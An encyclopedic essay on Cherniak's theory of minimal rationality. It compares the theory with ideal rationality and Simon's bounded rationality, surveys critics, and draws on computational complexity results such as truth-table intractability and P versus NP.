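# Cherniak's Minimal Rationality: How Rational a Finite Agent Must Be

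## Ideal rationality, Simon's bounded rationality and Cherniak's question

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak developed minimal rationality in the 1970s and 1980s as a standard of reasoning for agents with limited memory and time. An agent meets the standard if it takes some of the actions and draws some of the inferences that its beliefs and desires make appropriate, but not necessarily all of them. Cherniak's main claim is that anything below this standard has no beliefs. Philosophers and economists had usually used a much higher standard, ideal rationality, which requires an agent to take every appropriate action and draw every appropriate inference.

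The idea goes back to Cherniak's 1977 Berkeley dissertation, *Beliefs and Logical Abilities*. Cherniak published a series of papers from 1981 to 1984 and then the book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), which contains parts of the dissertation. According to the University of Maryland's page *Christopher Cherniak*, Cherniak's later research on how efficiently the brain lays out its wiring grew out of the same interest in agents with limited resources.

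### Holmes and the photograph

Cherniak's journal article *Minimal Rationality* (1981), which shares its title with his book, starts from the Sherlock Holmes story "A Scandal in Bohemia". Holmes needs to find where an opponent has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire" while the opponent is next door. Holmes watches as the opponent runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place. Cherniak remarks that not everyone would have thought of the trick, but that once the set-up is clear, it seems very easy to predict what the opponent will do.

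People make this prediction by supposing that the opponent wants to keep the photograph, believes that where there is smoke there is fire and that fire would destroy the photograph, and will act accordingly. Nobody makes it by studying the opponent's neurons or past responses to smoke. Cherniak also gives the more ordinary example of a pedestrian who steps into a crosswalk, betting their life on what a driver sees, believes and wants.

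If an opponent had all of those beliefs and desires but never put any two of them together, Holmes could not predict that the opponent "will act accordingly". The prediction requires the opponent to make inferences, which are steps from existing beliefs to a further one, such as from "there is smoke in that room" and "where there is smoke there is fire" to "that room is on fire". (Cherniak simplifies by treating beliefs as a set of sentences and an inference as the addition of a sentence to the set.) The prediction also requires some consistency, because an opponent who also believed that nothing in the room was burning might act on that belief instead. A set of beliefs is consistent if all its members could be true together. Inconsistencies can be open, like *p* alongside *not-p*, or tacit, like *p*, *if p then q*, and *not-q*, where someone has to draw an inference before the clash shows.

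So treating someone as having beliefs and desires apparently means treating them as rational to some degree, and the dispute is over how rational.

### The ideal for belief and the ideal for choice

Most philosophers, on Cherniak's account, had assumed without saying so that the degree was total. An agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would take every action that was apparently appropriate, meaning every action that would tend to satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. (The word "apparently" is there for cases like Holmes's opponent, who behaved quite sensibly about a fire that did not exist.)

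For belief, the most extreme form of the ideal is deductive closure, also called logical omniscience, in which the agent believes every logical consequence of what it believes. Cherniak's example is Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), a classic of epistemic logic, the logic of statements about what people know and believe. In such a system, if someone believes *p*, and *p* implies *q*, they believe *q*, however long the derivation. Parikh (2007) points out in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience* that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard basic principles about the whole numbers, would then know all its theorems, which is absurd.

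No human being could believe like this. A single belief has infinitely many consequences, since they include every logically valid sentence in the believer's language. Cherniak adds that most of them are so complex that a person could not state even one in a lifetime, let alone understand it. Hintikka knew that the system did not describe ordinary people. He wrote that it applies to the actual world only to the extent that ours comes close to being one of the "most knowledgeable of possible worlds", where people pursue everything that their knowledge implies to the end. Cherniak comments, "that is, not at all". Hintikka's fallback was to treat closure as a standard for criticism, by which a person who believes *p* but not its consequence *q* is open to reproach, whether or not anyone actually gets as far as *q*. But it is odd to reproach people for not doing what they could not do, and Cherniak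 rejects closure in this role too.

The matching ideal for choice is the maximization of expected utility. Suppose a gamble has possible outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and that u(x) measures how much the agent values an outcome. The gamble's expected utility is then

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

and the ideal agent picks the option for which V is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* has a simple pair of gambles, each of which either loses 10 euros or wins 20. If the chances are even, and the agent values money in proportion to its amount, the gamble is worth 5 euros. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds it is worth nothing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent behaves as if it were maximizing such a quantity provided its preferences satisfy a few conditions. It must be able to rank any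 two gambles without ever going round in a circle; it must not value any outcome infinitely more than another; and mixing two gambles with the same third one must not change how it ranks them.

The theory requires logical omniscience, even though it doesn't mention logic. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed this difficulty in 1967, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. To comply fully with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize, because the digit follows from things the person already knows. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would end in paradox, but he could not prove it.

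Closure still requires more than ideal choice does, because it includes useless inferences as well as those that bear on the chooser's desires. Cherniak grants this but thinks the difference helps very little, since most of the work of mathematics would be trivial for a creature that made every apparently useful inference.

### The finitary predicament

Cherniak calls the obstacle the finitary predicament, the condition of any agent with fixed limits on its cognitive capacities and available time. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, has no such limits. It reads and writes symbols one step at a time on an endless tape, and it can take any number of steps. Given some axioms in first-order logic, it can list their consequences so that each one eventually appears, though it never finishes the list. A person has finite memory and a finite life, and so could get through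 only a tiny part of the list.

Cherniak holds that this predicament applies to any finite creature, not just to one with a human brain. Even a creature with the resources of the entire galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would still be in it. Its limits would be vastly higher than ours, but any fixed limit falls short of an infinite set of consequences.

Against deductive closure this seems to me unanswerable in substance, whatever one thinks of the rest.

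The fact that agents are finite is not enough to refute the weaker ideal, which requires only the useful inferences, because those might be few and short. Cherniak needs evidence that some of them take more time or memory than any real agent has, and he later looked for it in the mathematical theory of computation.

An agent in the finitary predicament cannot reach the ideal, and it would usually be foolish to try. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, points out that a person could spend a lifetime collecting information of no foreseeable use and miss things whose value was obvious at the time.

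### Simon on choosing with limited means

The same problem had come up in economics decades earlier, in the work of Herbert Simon, who studied organizations, psychology and computing and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that he first met it in 1934–35, while studying how Milwaukee's school board and public works department jointly ran the city's public recreation. The two sides agreed on their aims but quarrelled constantly over how to split money between playground upkeep and play supervision. The textbooks said that they should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. Simon concluded that they didn't because nobody had any way to measure this.

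*Administrative Behavior* (1947) grew out of puzzles of this kind. In it Simon described what full rationality would require and how far real administrators fall short. They consider only a few of the possible courses of action, know only some of the consequences of each, and have to imagine how much they will value those consequences when they occur. Bounded rationality is Simon's name for choice by agents with limited information, time and computing ability, and many writers date the idea to this book. Barros, in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, calls that an anachronism, arguing that in 1947 Simon still took maximization as the model and was marking the limits of its application. Simon gave a similar account in his Nobel lecture. He said that the book had treated bounded rationality largely as a "residual category", meaning whatever falls short of omniscience, and that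 he explained how limited agents do choose only in papers of 1955 and 1956.

Simon's central example is in his 1955 paper, which McSweeney presents in an *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Someone selling a house considers any offer of at least 15,000 dollars satisfactory. To the objection that a rational seller would prefer 25,000 to 16,000, Simon replied that offers may come one at a time, and that the seller may have to take or refuse each before seeing the next. More generally, the agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and stops on finding one. The agent need not survey every alternative or attach a probability to every outcome.

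Simon named this satisficing in 1956, and the phrase "bounded rationality" seems to have first appeared in print in *Models of Man* (1957). There Simon states the principle, which Barros quotes, that the mind's capacity for solving complex problems is very small compared with the problems it would have to solve for objectively rational behaviour, "or even for a reasonable approximation to such objective rationality". The last clause rules out the view that people are close enough to the ideal for the difference not to matter.

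The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* raises the problem of how to decide what counts as good enough. A car buyer whose threshold is too low will take the first car on the lot, and working out the right threshold may be as hard as finding the best car. Simon answered that nobody has to work it out, because aspirations rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. This explains where a threshold could come from without heavy calculation, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible one, especially for someone who buys a car once in ten years.

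Economists suggested instead that the theory keep maximization and count search as one of the costs. George Stigler developed this idea in 1961, using the purchase of a used car as his example. Simon had shown that the mathematics could work, but he still thought it was the wrong account of what people do, because it would require them to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complex for them.

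### What Cherniak took from Simon, and what he asked instead

In the 1981 article, Cherniak cites Simon's *Models of Man* as one of the earliest and most influential discussions of what goes wrong when a theory assumes perfect information or perfect rationality, and complains that philosophers of mind had paid the issue little attention. In a later note, Cherniak credits Simon with a similar point to his own, that an agent ought to satisfice and not maximize. The note also argues against maximizing over the use of cognitive resources. Deciding how much to think itself takes thought, so the agent would first have to decide how much to think about that, and so on endlessly. Simon had objected to Stigler that the calculation is too hard, whereas Cherniak objects that it can never begin. An argument about memory in Cherniak's 1983 paper also draws on Simon's remark in *Administrative Behavior*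 about the "mosaic" character of human behaviour.

Simon's project resembles only part of Cherniak's. Simon assumes an agent with goals and some beliefs about how to reach them, and asks how it chooses and how it should choose. Cherniak asks how rational a creature must be "to qualify as having a cognitive system". If a house seller turns down a good offer for no reason, under Simon's theory this is a bad choice or a bad prediction. If a creature never drew any useful inference from anything it supposedly believed, Cherniak would say that it had no beliefs.

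The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies both Simon and Cherniak as changing the normative standard, that is, as lowering what we may demand of a good reasoner. This fits Simon, and it fits the part of Cherniak's work that deals with what an agent ought to infer. The standard there is pragmatic rationality, which requires all and only the sound inferences that are feasible for the agent and apparently useful to it. Even here the match with satisficing is loose, since "all" is a stricter requirement than "good enough". The classification does not fit minimal rationality, which is a condition for being a reasoner of any kind. A person can meet that condition and still reason poorly. Cherniak needs the two standards to differ because people who miss an obvious conclusion through forgetfulness have fallen short of what they ought to infer, but plainly still have beliefs.

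The two questions also require different evidence. Simon wanted economists to observe how firms make decisions, and was willing to let the findings refute either theory. Cherniak holds that a few apparent counterexamples could not overturn the minimal conditions, because these conditions are too central to the practice of explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs. Whether they are that central depends on how the practice works, and whether it could work with a stricter condition or with none.

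## The argument from how we predict one another, and its critics

Cherniak bases his case for minimal rationality on the fact that people predict one another fairly well by working out what others believe and want. He argues that they could not do this if having beliefs required perfect rationality, or if it required none.

### The conditions

The basic requirement, the minimal general rationality condition, is that an agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that are appropriate according to its own beliefs.

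This condition is too easy to meet on its own. A creature that moved at random would eventually do a few things that suited any given set of beliefs. So Cherniak adds a "negative rationality" requirement that the agent not attempt too many inappropriate actions. The word "would" in the condition also helps, because it makes the condition cover what the agent would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does.

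Two narrower conditions follow from the general one. Under the minimal inference condition, the agent would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that are apparently appropriate. ("Sound" here means only that the conclusion follows from the premises.) The agent must therefore pick out some of the inferences worth attempting and succeed at some of those it attempts. Someone who only derived "p and p" from p, and then ever longer conjunctions of p, would make no logical mistakes but would fail the condition, because they would never pick a useful inference. The agent need not put its inferences into words. When a young child's beliefs and desires cause it to act suitably, Cherniak counts that as the child concluding that the action is desirable.

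Under the minimal consistency condition, if inconsistencies arose among the agent's beliefs, it would eliminate some of them, but not necessarily all.

These conditions are all necessary for having beliefs. Cherniak leaves open whether a creature that met them would have all the logical ability that belief requires.

### From every inference to none

Cherniak illustrates the inference condition with someone who believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. The person also believes they are below the dam and would drown if it broke, and they do not want to die. Cherniak uses the example only for the lower end of the scale, but it can illustrate every standard he ranks.

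| Standard | Inferences it requires | The person below the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive closure | All sound ones | Must conclude that the dam will break, but also that it will break or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end |
| Ideal inference condition | All sound ones that are apparently useful | Can forget about the moon, but must find every conclusion that would help, such as the quickest way out through a large road network, however long the calculation |
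| Pragmatic rationality | All of the useful ones that are feasible for this agent | Must conclude that the dam will break and that it is time to leave, but may settle for a decent route |
| Minimal inference condition | Some of the useful ones | May overlook the danger through distraction, but must draw enough other useful conclusions |
| Assent theory of belief | None | Would agree to both sentences if asked, and may sit at home until the water arrives |

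According to the assent theory, people believe whatever they would affirm. Bertrand Russell held a version of it in which believing a proposition means having it in mind with a "feeling of assent".

The minimal condition allows for lapses but not for a complete incapacity. A person who forgets the two beliefs about the dam once still holds them, but Cherniak denies that they hold them if they would never put them to any use, even with their life at stake. The condition is also stricter for beliefs that the person has in mind at the same moment. If someone has in mind both that their trumpet playing angers the landlord and that they are playing now, it would be very odd if they could not conclude that the landlord will be angry. Missing that conclusion is an ordinary mistake if they have not yet put the two thoughts together.

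### The argument by elimination

Cherniak argues for the minimal conditions by ruling out the alternatives. If belief required no rationality, learning that someone has the two beliefs about the dam would give no reason to expect them to run rather than stay, and nothing they did could count against the claim that they have those beliefs. If belief required ideal rationality, no human being would have beliefs, and there would again be nothing to predict from. Since people do predict each other from beliefs, the requirement they use must lie in between.

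Cherniak argues against the ideal using Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. When he wrote, many people had wanted all their lives to know whether it follows from the accepted axioms of number theory, and nobody had found out. (He specifies second-order logic, in which either the conjecture or its negation follows from the axioms, so there was a conclusion they had missed either way.) Yet nobody would deny that these people believed the axioms. A later proof would not undermine the example, which depends only on what people believed while they were still unable to reach the conclusion.

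Economists often compare utility maximization to the ideal gas laws, which assume perfectly elastic particles of no size and still describe real gases quite well. Cherniak thinks this comparison is wrong for many situations. When finding the best action is as hard as settling Goldbach's conjecture, people are not significantly more likely to choose it than they would be by chance. He suggests that the ideal is then more like phlogiston theory, the discarded theory of combustion. Theorists tend not to notice this because they can't identify the best action either. Cherniak calls it "a sulk because of human finitude" to insist on the ideal anyway and so give up on predicting people.

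Cherniak's argument by elimination is persuasive as an account of how people explain behaviour. They expect others to draw some conclusions and forgive them for missing many more. But Cherniak also wants to show that a creature that drew no useful inferences would have no beliefs. He therefore needs the further premise that guiding action is part of what a belief is. Without it, such a creature might have beliefs even though attributing them to it would be useless.

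A follower of Russell could reject that premise by saying that most people do reason, that everyday prediction relies on this, and that a person who never reasoned would be unpredictable but would still believe whatever they assented to. Cherniak would presumably reply that such "beliefs" serve none of the purposes for which anyone wants the concept. That seems reasonable, but it is an argument about which concept of belief is worth having. The lower limit is therefore less secure than the upper one, which depends only on people having beliefs and being finite.

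### Dennett, Davidson and the pass mark

The upper limit bears on whether beliefs are real. If only an ideally rational creature could have beliefs, then "she believes the dam will break" is never literally true of a human, and beliefs are at most what Cherniak calls "useful myths".

Cherniak finds this position in Daniel Dennett's paper "Intentional Systems" (1971). Dennett began by discussing systems whose behaviour we can sometimes predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. By the end, he held that we must stop talking of belief and look at design or physical make-up to predict what actual believers do. Cherniak notes that Dennett seemed to reject this conclusion in a later draft, but kept the assumption of ideal rationality.

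Donald Davidson held that strict laws exist only for the physical world and that explanations in terms of belief cannot yield accurate predictions. In one passage he asks only that we find "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in people. In another, he doubts that we could clearly say what would convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Cherniak answers that people often have such preferences, and that psychologists have a whole area of research on these inconsistencies.

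Finite and careless creatures can meet the minimal conditions, so if those conditions are right, one reason for treating beliefs as fictions disappears. Someone could still have other grounds for doubting that beliefs are real, and Cherniak says he is not trying to answer every argument against a predictive theory of belief.

Dennett had also raised a difficulty for any standard lower than perfection, asking "what will guide our choice?" He saw no rationale for singling out some of a belief's consequences as the ones a believer must accept, whether the believer is one particular person, any earthling or any ten-year-old girl.

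Cherniak answers that the psychology of the particular subject guides the choice. People who attribute beliefs already have a rough theory of which inferences others find easy. They expect someone who accepts "if p then q" to see that "if not q then not p". They are much less confident that someone will get from "there is something such that, if it is F, everything is G" to "if everything is F, everything is G", although this inference is equally valid. Cherniak calls such a theory a theory of feasible inferences. It supplies a feasibility ordering, which ranks kinds of inference by how easy they are for a given agent. Which inferences to expect also depends on how the agent's memory brings beliefs together.

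A person's failure to make very hard inferences is then no evidence that they lack beliefs. Dennett had written that our grounds for ascribing beliefs weaken as we uncover irrationality. Cherniak replies that if an inference would take a human being longer than the universe will last, we know why the person didn't make it.

This answers part of the challenge. Psychology can show which inferences are easy for a ten-year-old, but it does not settle how many of the easy ones she must make. Cherniak accepts that the condition stays vague but thinks this does little harm. We can warn someone not to sit on an antique chair if we know that it is fragile, and we have neither the time nor the need to measure the load that would break it. The procedure is also somewhat circular, since an observer must already have some idea of what a stranger believes to learn which inferences the stranger finds easy.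 This is manageable when the stranger is human, because we start with a good deal of knowledge about people in general, but it would be harder with a very unfamiliar creature.

### What an agent ought to infer

Pragmatic rationality requires more of a person than having beliefs does. Cherniak describes someone who has established that p implies q, has used this in several proofs, and has now proved p as well. They need q to finish another proof but haven't noticed that it follows. They ought to have inferred q, but they still believe p. In Cherniak's view, ideal standards look more plausible than they should because philosophers confuse what a person must do to have beliefs with what a person ought to do.

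Cherniak holds that a person has no obligation to make an inference that is beyond their ability or has no foreseeable use. De Benedetto and Marra (2024), in *Logical norms as defeasible obligations*, describe such cases differently. They hold that we always have a logical obligation to believe what follows from our beliefs, but that other obligations can defeat it, including obligations to save time, effort, attention and memory. In their view, what a person ought to do all things considered depends on how these obligations weigh against each other, and the principle that "ought" implies "can" applies only to this final verdict.

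One of their examples is an author who believes each sentence of their book but, out of modesty, also believes that the book contains a mistake. If the book consists of three easy sentences, De Benedetto and Marra think the author ought to believe the whole of it. With a thousand sentences, the whole is too much to attend to, and the obligation to be consistent gives way. (The author's doubt might equally come from experience of how often long books contain errors, in which case attention has little to do with it.)

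Two points count in favour of the critics' view. An inference is valid even if nobody has time to make it, and people do criticize one another for inconsistency. But the critics also say that someone who does not fulfil a defeated obligation has violated a duty. That would mean we all violate infinitely many duties at every moment, including the duty to believe that either the dam will break or the moon is made of cheese. It is hard to see how this could support criticizing anybody. Both views can agree about what the person below the dam should actually infer, so Cherniak's seems simpler.

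### Reasoning about what to reason about

An agent that makes only useful inferences has to select them. If it selects them by reasoning about which would be useful, that reasoning consists of further inferences, which it must also select, so it can never begin.

Cherniak's solution is that people must select inferences largely without reasoning. In many cases a nonconscious mechanism directs a person's thinking, and the person never decides to make the inference. They may have learned this mechanism as a habit of thought or inherited it through natural selection. Cherniak offers this only as a first step, and it leaves the mechanism unexplained, but it stops the regress if such mechanisms exist and work reasonably well.

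*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) discusses a similar regress about what it is rational to do. Suppose you are deciding how much to save for retirement. You could pick an amount, first choose a method for deciding on the amount, or first think about how to choose a method, and so on. Some theorists have tried to solve the infinite series of problems all at once. Thorstad objects that the resulting problems look nothing like those that limited agents face.

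Thorstad's own proposal judges each level separately. An action is rational if no alternative action is better, and a way of deliberating is rational if no alternative way is better, taking into account the time and effort of thinking. The verdicts can differ, as in a well-known puzzle where a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Thorstad judges their belief irrational, but thinks it may have been rational for them to rely on the quick method, since checking every quick answer would take too much effort. On many views, people face only the first few levels because they cannot deliberate about the higher ones. Even when choosing a method, they may rely on feelings, such as a sense that an answer is not quite right, rather than explicit beliefs about their own thinking.

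This resembles Cherniak's solution in that reasoning stops at some point and something simpler takes over. It also weakens Cherniak's objection to maximizing the use of one's own cognitive resources, which was that the agent would have to calculate how much to calculate, and so on. An agent can do what is best without having worked out that it is best. The regress is therefore a problem for people who try to reach the maximum by calculation, but maximization can still serve as a standard for judging them afterwards.

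Thorstad classes Cherniak among those who respond to human limits by weakening the standards of rationality. But he adds that Cherniak mainly wanted to know when it is appropriate to describe agents as having beliefs and desires, and that this may be a separate and compatible project.

### Can any single inference be missing?

Cherniak's 1981 article on minimal rationality left open whether every believer must be able to make certain very obvious inferences. In the companion paper *Feasible Inferences* (1981), he concludes that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but that no particular inference is indispensable.

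Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, points out that on Cherniak's position a creature's feasibility ordering could be the reverse of a human's. The creature might do advanced logic yet be unable to infer "A" from "A and B". According to Evnine, Cherniak accepts this consequence, and other philosophers have been too quick to follow him. Evnine counts a 1994 paper by Biro and Ludwig among the few explicit arguments against Cherniak's position.

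Evnine's argument about "and" runs as follows.

1. Take any creature that can grasp a theory, in the modest sense of having a view about some part of its world. People in the Stone Age could do this as surely as scientists can.
2. A theory is either a long conjunction or a set of propositions. If it is a conjunction, the creature already grasps conjunctions. If it is a set, the creature must grasp the members together as a unit, and the way we understand of uniting propositions is to join them with "and".
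3. So far, the creature might have a concept that is true in the same cases as "and" without seeing how the whole relates to its parts. But what makes a set the set it is, is its members. To grasp this particular theory, the creature must recognize that each member is necessary to it and that together they are sufficient.
4. If each member is necessary, the creature must be able to infer A from the whole, and likewise B. If together they are sufficient, it must be able to infer the whole from A and B. These are the usual rules for "and".
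5. When a creature treats these rules as basic to one of its concepts, we should interpret it charitably, as having a concept for which the rules are valid. That concept is conjunction.

Evnine similarly argues that a creature that makes inferences with some understanding must see their conclusions as conditional on their premises. It must therefore have some concept of "if" that lets it infer B from "if A then B" and A. Evnine does not claim that rational creatures must have every textbook rule. Many people refuse to infer "A or B" from A, even after coaching, so that rule can hardly be necessary for rationality.

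The argument's weak point is the move from using several beliefs together to grasping them as one thing. A person could act on all their beliefs about the dam without forming a single belief that joins them. A young child might have beliefs that guide its behaviour but no theories in Evnine's sense. Evnine allows for this by claiming only that if the ability to grasp theories is necessary for rationality, then so is the ability to use "and". Since Cherniak asks what it takes to have beliefs, the argument may not apply to a simple enough believer.

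Evnine's argument is harder to avoid in the case of the accomplished logician who cannot infer "A" from "A and B". Someone who can follow an advanced proof has to hold many propositions together and know which ones the proof uses. If they could not extract any one of them, it would be hard to say in what sense they had followed the proof. The argument therefore counts against the upside-down ordering but still allows for believers with very little logic.

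### Which consequences must a believer see?

In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek tries to make Cherniak's "some" more definite. Hoek takes Cherniak to mean that a minimally rational person may miss remote consequences of their beliefs but generally sees the direct ones, and asks which consequences are direct.

A long chain of easy steps can lead to a very remote conclusion, so if believers had to see every direct consequence of their beliefs, and every direct consequence of those, they might end up logically omniscient. Hoek avoids this by counting an inference as direct only if it takes no effort, since any number of effortless steps still takes no effort. The step from "A and B" to "A" is the natural candidate. Anyone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped seems already to believe that tigers are striped.

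But even the modest rule that anyone who believes a conjunction believes its parts causes trouble for a common theory, on which the content of a belief is the set of possible situations in which it is true. If p implies q, then p is true in exactly the same situations as "p and q". On this theory, anyone who believes p therefore believes "p and q" and, by the rule, believes q. It follows that people believe everything implied by any single belief they hold. Theories that treat beliefs as sentences avoid this problem, but Hoek complains that they offer no principled reason for counting one rule as direct and not another.

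Hoek proposes instead that beliefs are answers to questions. A question divides the possibilities into groups, one for each complete answer. One question is part of another if completely answering the second also answers the first, as "What month is it?" is part of "What date is it?". Hoek requires that a person's beliefs about a question match their beliefs about all its parts, and that the person not believe a flat absurdity. Someone who thinks it is 13 March must therefore also think it is March, but someone who thinks a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs need not think it holds 156 eggs, because they may not have considered how many eggs it holds.

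In Hoek's theory, whether the person below the dam sees the danger depends on which question they have asked. They might hold the belief "if it rains, the dam will break" simply as a "yes" to the question whether that is so. "Is it raining?" is not part of that question, so they can believe that it is raining and still not conclude that the dam will break. If they hold the same belief as a partial answer to the larger question "Is it raining, and will the dam break?", their views about the parts have to match, so if they believe that it is raining, they must also believe that the dam will break.

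Hoek's account draws a sharper boundary than Cherniak's and explains how people can miss easy conclusions. It is also stricter in places. Hoek's believer can never accept "A and B" without accepting A, whereas Cherniak allows any single inference to be missing. Nor can someone who has asked the larger question about the dam be forgetful about the parts of that question. Hoek thinks the constraints are strong enough to support everyday predictions of behaviour, but grants that this needs more work.

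## Evidence from computation theory and the study of memory

Cherniak uses the theory of computation to argue that some useful conclusions take far too long to reach, and the psychology of memory to explain why people also miss conclusions they could reach in a moment.

### Questions no computer can settle

In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can always determine whether one statement follows from others in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". (An algorithm is a procedure with fixed rules that a computer could follow and that always ends with an answer.) A computer that lists consequences one by one will eventually reach any conclusion that follows. But if a conclusion hasn't appeared yet, the list doesn't show whether it ever will. Church's theorem implies that no other procedure avoids this problem in every case.

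An ideal reasoner can always tell whether a conclusion follows, which no computer could do even with unlimited memory and time. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of this simple point.

The theorem is a weaker objection to the ideal of drawing only the useful conclusions, because it rules out only a single procedure that answers every question. The questions that matter to a person might belong to a simpler part of logic that does have a procedure, such as propositional logic, which covers only how whole sentences combine through words like "and", "not" and "if". The difficulty in propositional logic is how long the procedure takes.

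### The sum about 138 beliefs

Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that the dam will not break. These three beliefs are built from two basic statements, "it is raining" and "the dam will break". A truth table lists every way the basic statements could be true or false, here in four lines. The beliefs are consistent if all of them are true on at least one line. They are not all true on any of the four, so the beliefs are inconsistent.

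The method always works, but each new basic statement doubles the length of the table, because every old line splits into one where the new statement is true and one where it is false. A table for n statements has 2ⁿ lines. Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton and that has been running since the Big Bang. It could not have finished the table for 138 statements. (He describes them as 138 logically independent beliefs. But beliefs that were all independent of one another would automatically be consistent, so it is better to think of them as the basic statements from which a person's beliefs are built.)

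Cherniak's figures for the universe and the proton are now out of date, but correcting them hardly changes the answer.

| | Cherniak's figures | Current figures |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the universe | 20 billion years | 13.8 billion years |
| Diameter of a proton | 1 femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres) | About 1.7 femtometres |
| Time to check one line | 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds | 5.7 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds |
| Lines checked since the Big Bang | 1.9 × 10⁴¹ | 7.7 × 10⁴⁰ |
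| Largest table finished | 137 statements | 135 statements |

(The 1988 article prints the time per line as 2.9 × 10⁻²³ seconds. This must be a slip, since its own values for the proton and the speed of light give the shorter time in the table, and its total is roughly right for that time.)

A faster machine barely helps, because doubling the speed adds only one statement, and a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more. People have far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak's rough estimate for everything stored in a human mind is in the millions.

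A problem like this is intractable if it can be solved in principle, but every method for solving it takes a number of steps that grows too fast to be practical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, complexity theorists usually count a problem as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. For 138 statements, n³ is about 2.6 million steps, which an ordinary computer can complete in a moment.

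### Better methods than truth tables

The obvious objection is that a sensible person wouldn't check their beliefs with a truth table. Programs called satisfiability solvers, which look for a way to make a set of statements true together, solve many practical problems with far more than 138 basic statements. They can do this because they don't go through the table line by line. If a solver finds that "it is raining" and "the dam will hold" cannot both be true given the other beliefs, it can discard every line where both are true, which is a quarter of the table.

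But such methods also have hard cases. One is the principle that if you put eleven pigeons into ten holes, at least two must share a hole. This is obvious to a person, and it can be written in propositional logic for any number of pigeons. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that in resolution, the system of reasoning behind many automated provers, the length of its proofs grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Samuel Buss later showed that other familiar systems have much shorter proofs, so the difficulty does not extend to reasoning in general. Haken's result leaves open whether some method is fast on every problem.

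Nobody has found a fast method for testing whether a set of beliefs is consistent, and whether one exists is the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions are quick to check. Consistency is in NP because it is easy to confirm that a given line of the truth table makes every belief true. It is also one of the hardest problems in NP, because a fast method for it would give fast methods for all the others.

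Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that people had regarded this as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s. If P turned out to equal NP, testing consistency in propositional logic would no longer count as intractable, though the polynomial-time method might still be too slow to use. Church's theorem would still hold.

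A harder objection for Cherniak is that all of this concerns the worst cases, which may be rare. He himself mentions the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under a set of limits. It can be extremely slow on some problems, but Stephen Smale proved that such problems are in a certain sense uncommon. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances in computing already bring most of the practical benefits that P = NP would bring, while our cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. Some hard cases, such as these codes, still matter to people and turn up every day.

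I think the result is enough to rule out the ideal, because an ideally rational agent has to succeed on every useful question, and at least one is out of its reach. But the result doesn't show how far people must fall short of the ideal, because it doesn't establish that the beliefs people use in daily life are hard to check, or how often a sensible person should expect to fail.

Some logicians have included the difficulty of computation in their account of knowledge. Artemov and Kuznets, in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (2009), point out that a logically omniscient agent who knew the product of two primes would know both primes. Under their test, a logic of knowledge avoids omniscience if, whenever it yields a statement of the form "F is known", someone can find a proof of F in a time polynomial in the length of that statement. The usual logics of knowledge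 fail this test unless P = NP, because finding a proof can require an enormous search even when the statement is short. Artemov and Kuznets prefer logics whose statements have the form "t is a justification for F", which pass because t records how to prove F. A difficult piece of knowledge then takes a long statement to express, so the logic no longer attributes it to an agent without reflecting the work it requires.

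### Methods that sometimes fail

Cherniak concludes that people have to use what he calls "quick and dirty" methods, which take little computation but sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. He thinks relying on one can be rational, because the alternative is a perfect method that never finishes, and a quick method can still do much better than guessing.

This affects how we should interpret experiments on human error. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether an English word is more likely to begin with "r" or to have "r" as its third letter. Most people choose the first, although the second is more common. They seem to judge by how easily examples come to mind, and words are much easier to recall by their first letter. On Cherniak's view, before we take the mistake as evidence that people are irrational, we should ask how much time and effort they would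 need to avoid such mistakes, and how well the same shortcut works on the questions they usually face. Things that come easily to mind often are common, and nobody can count all the words they know before answering.

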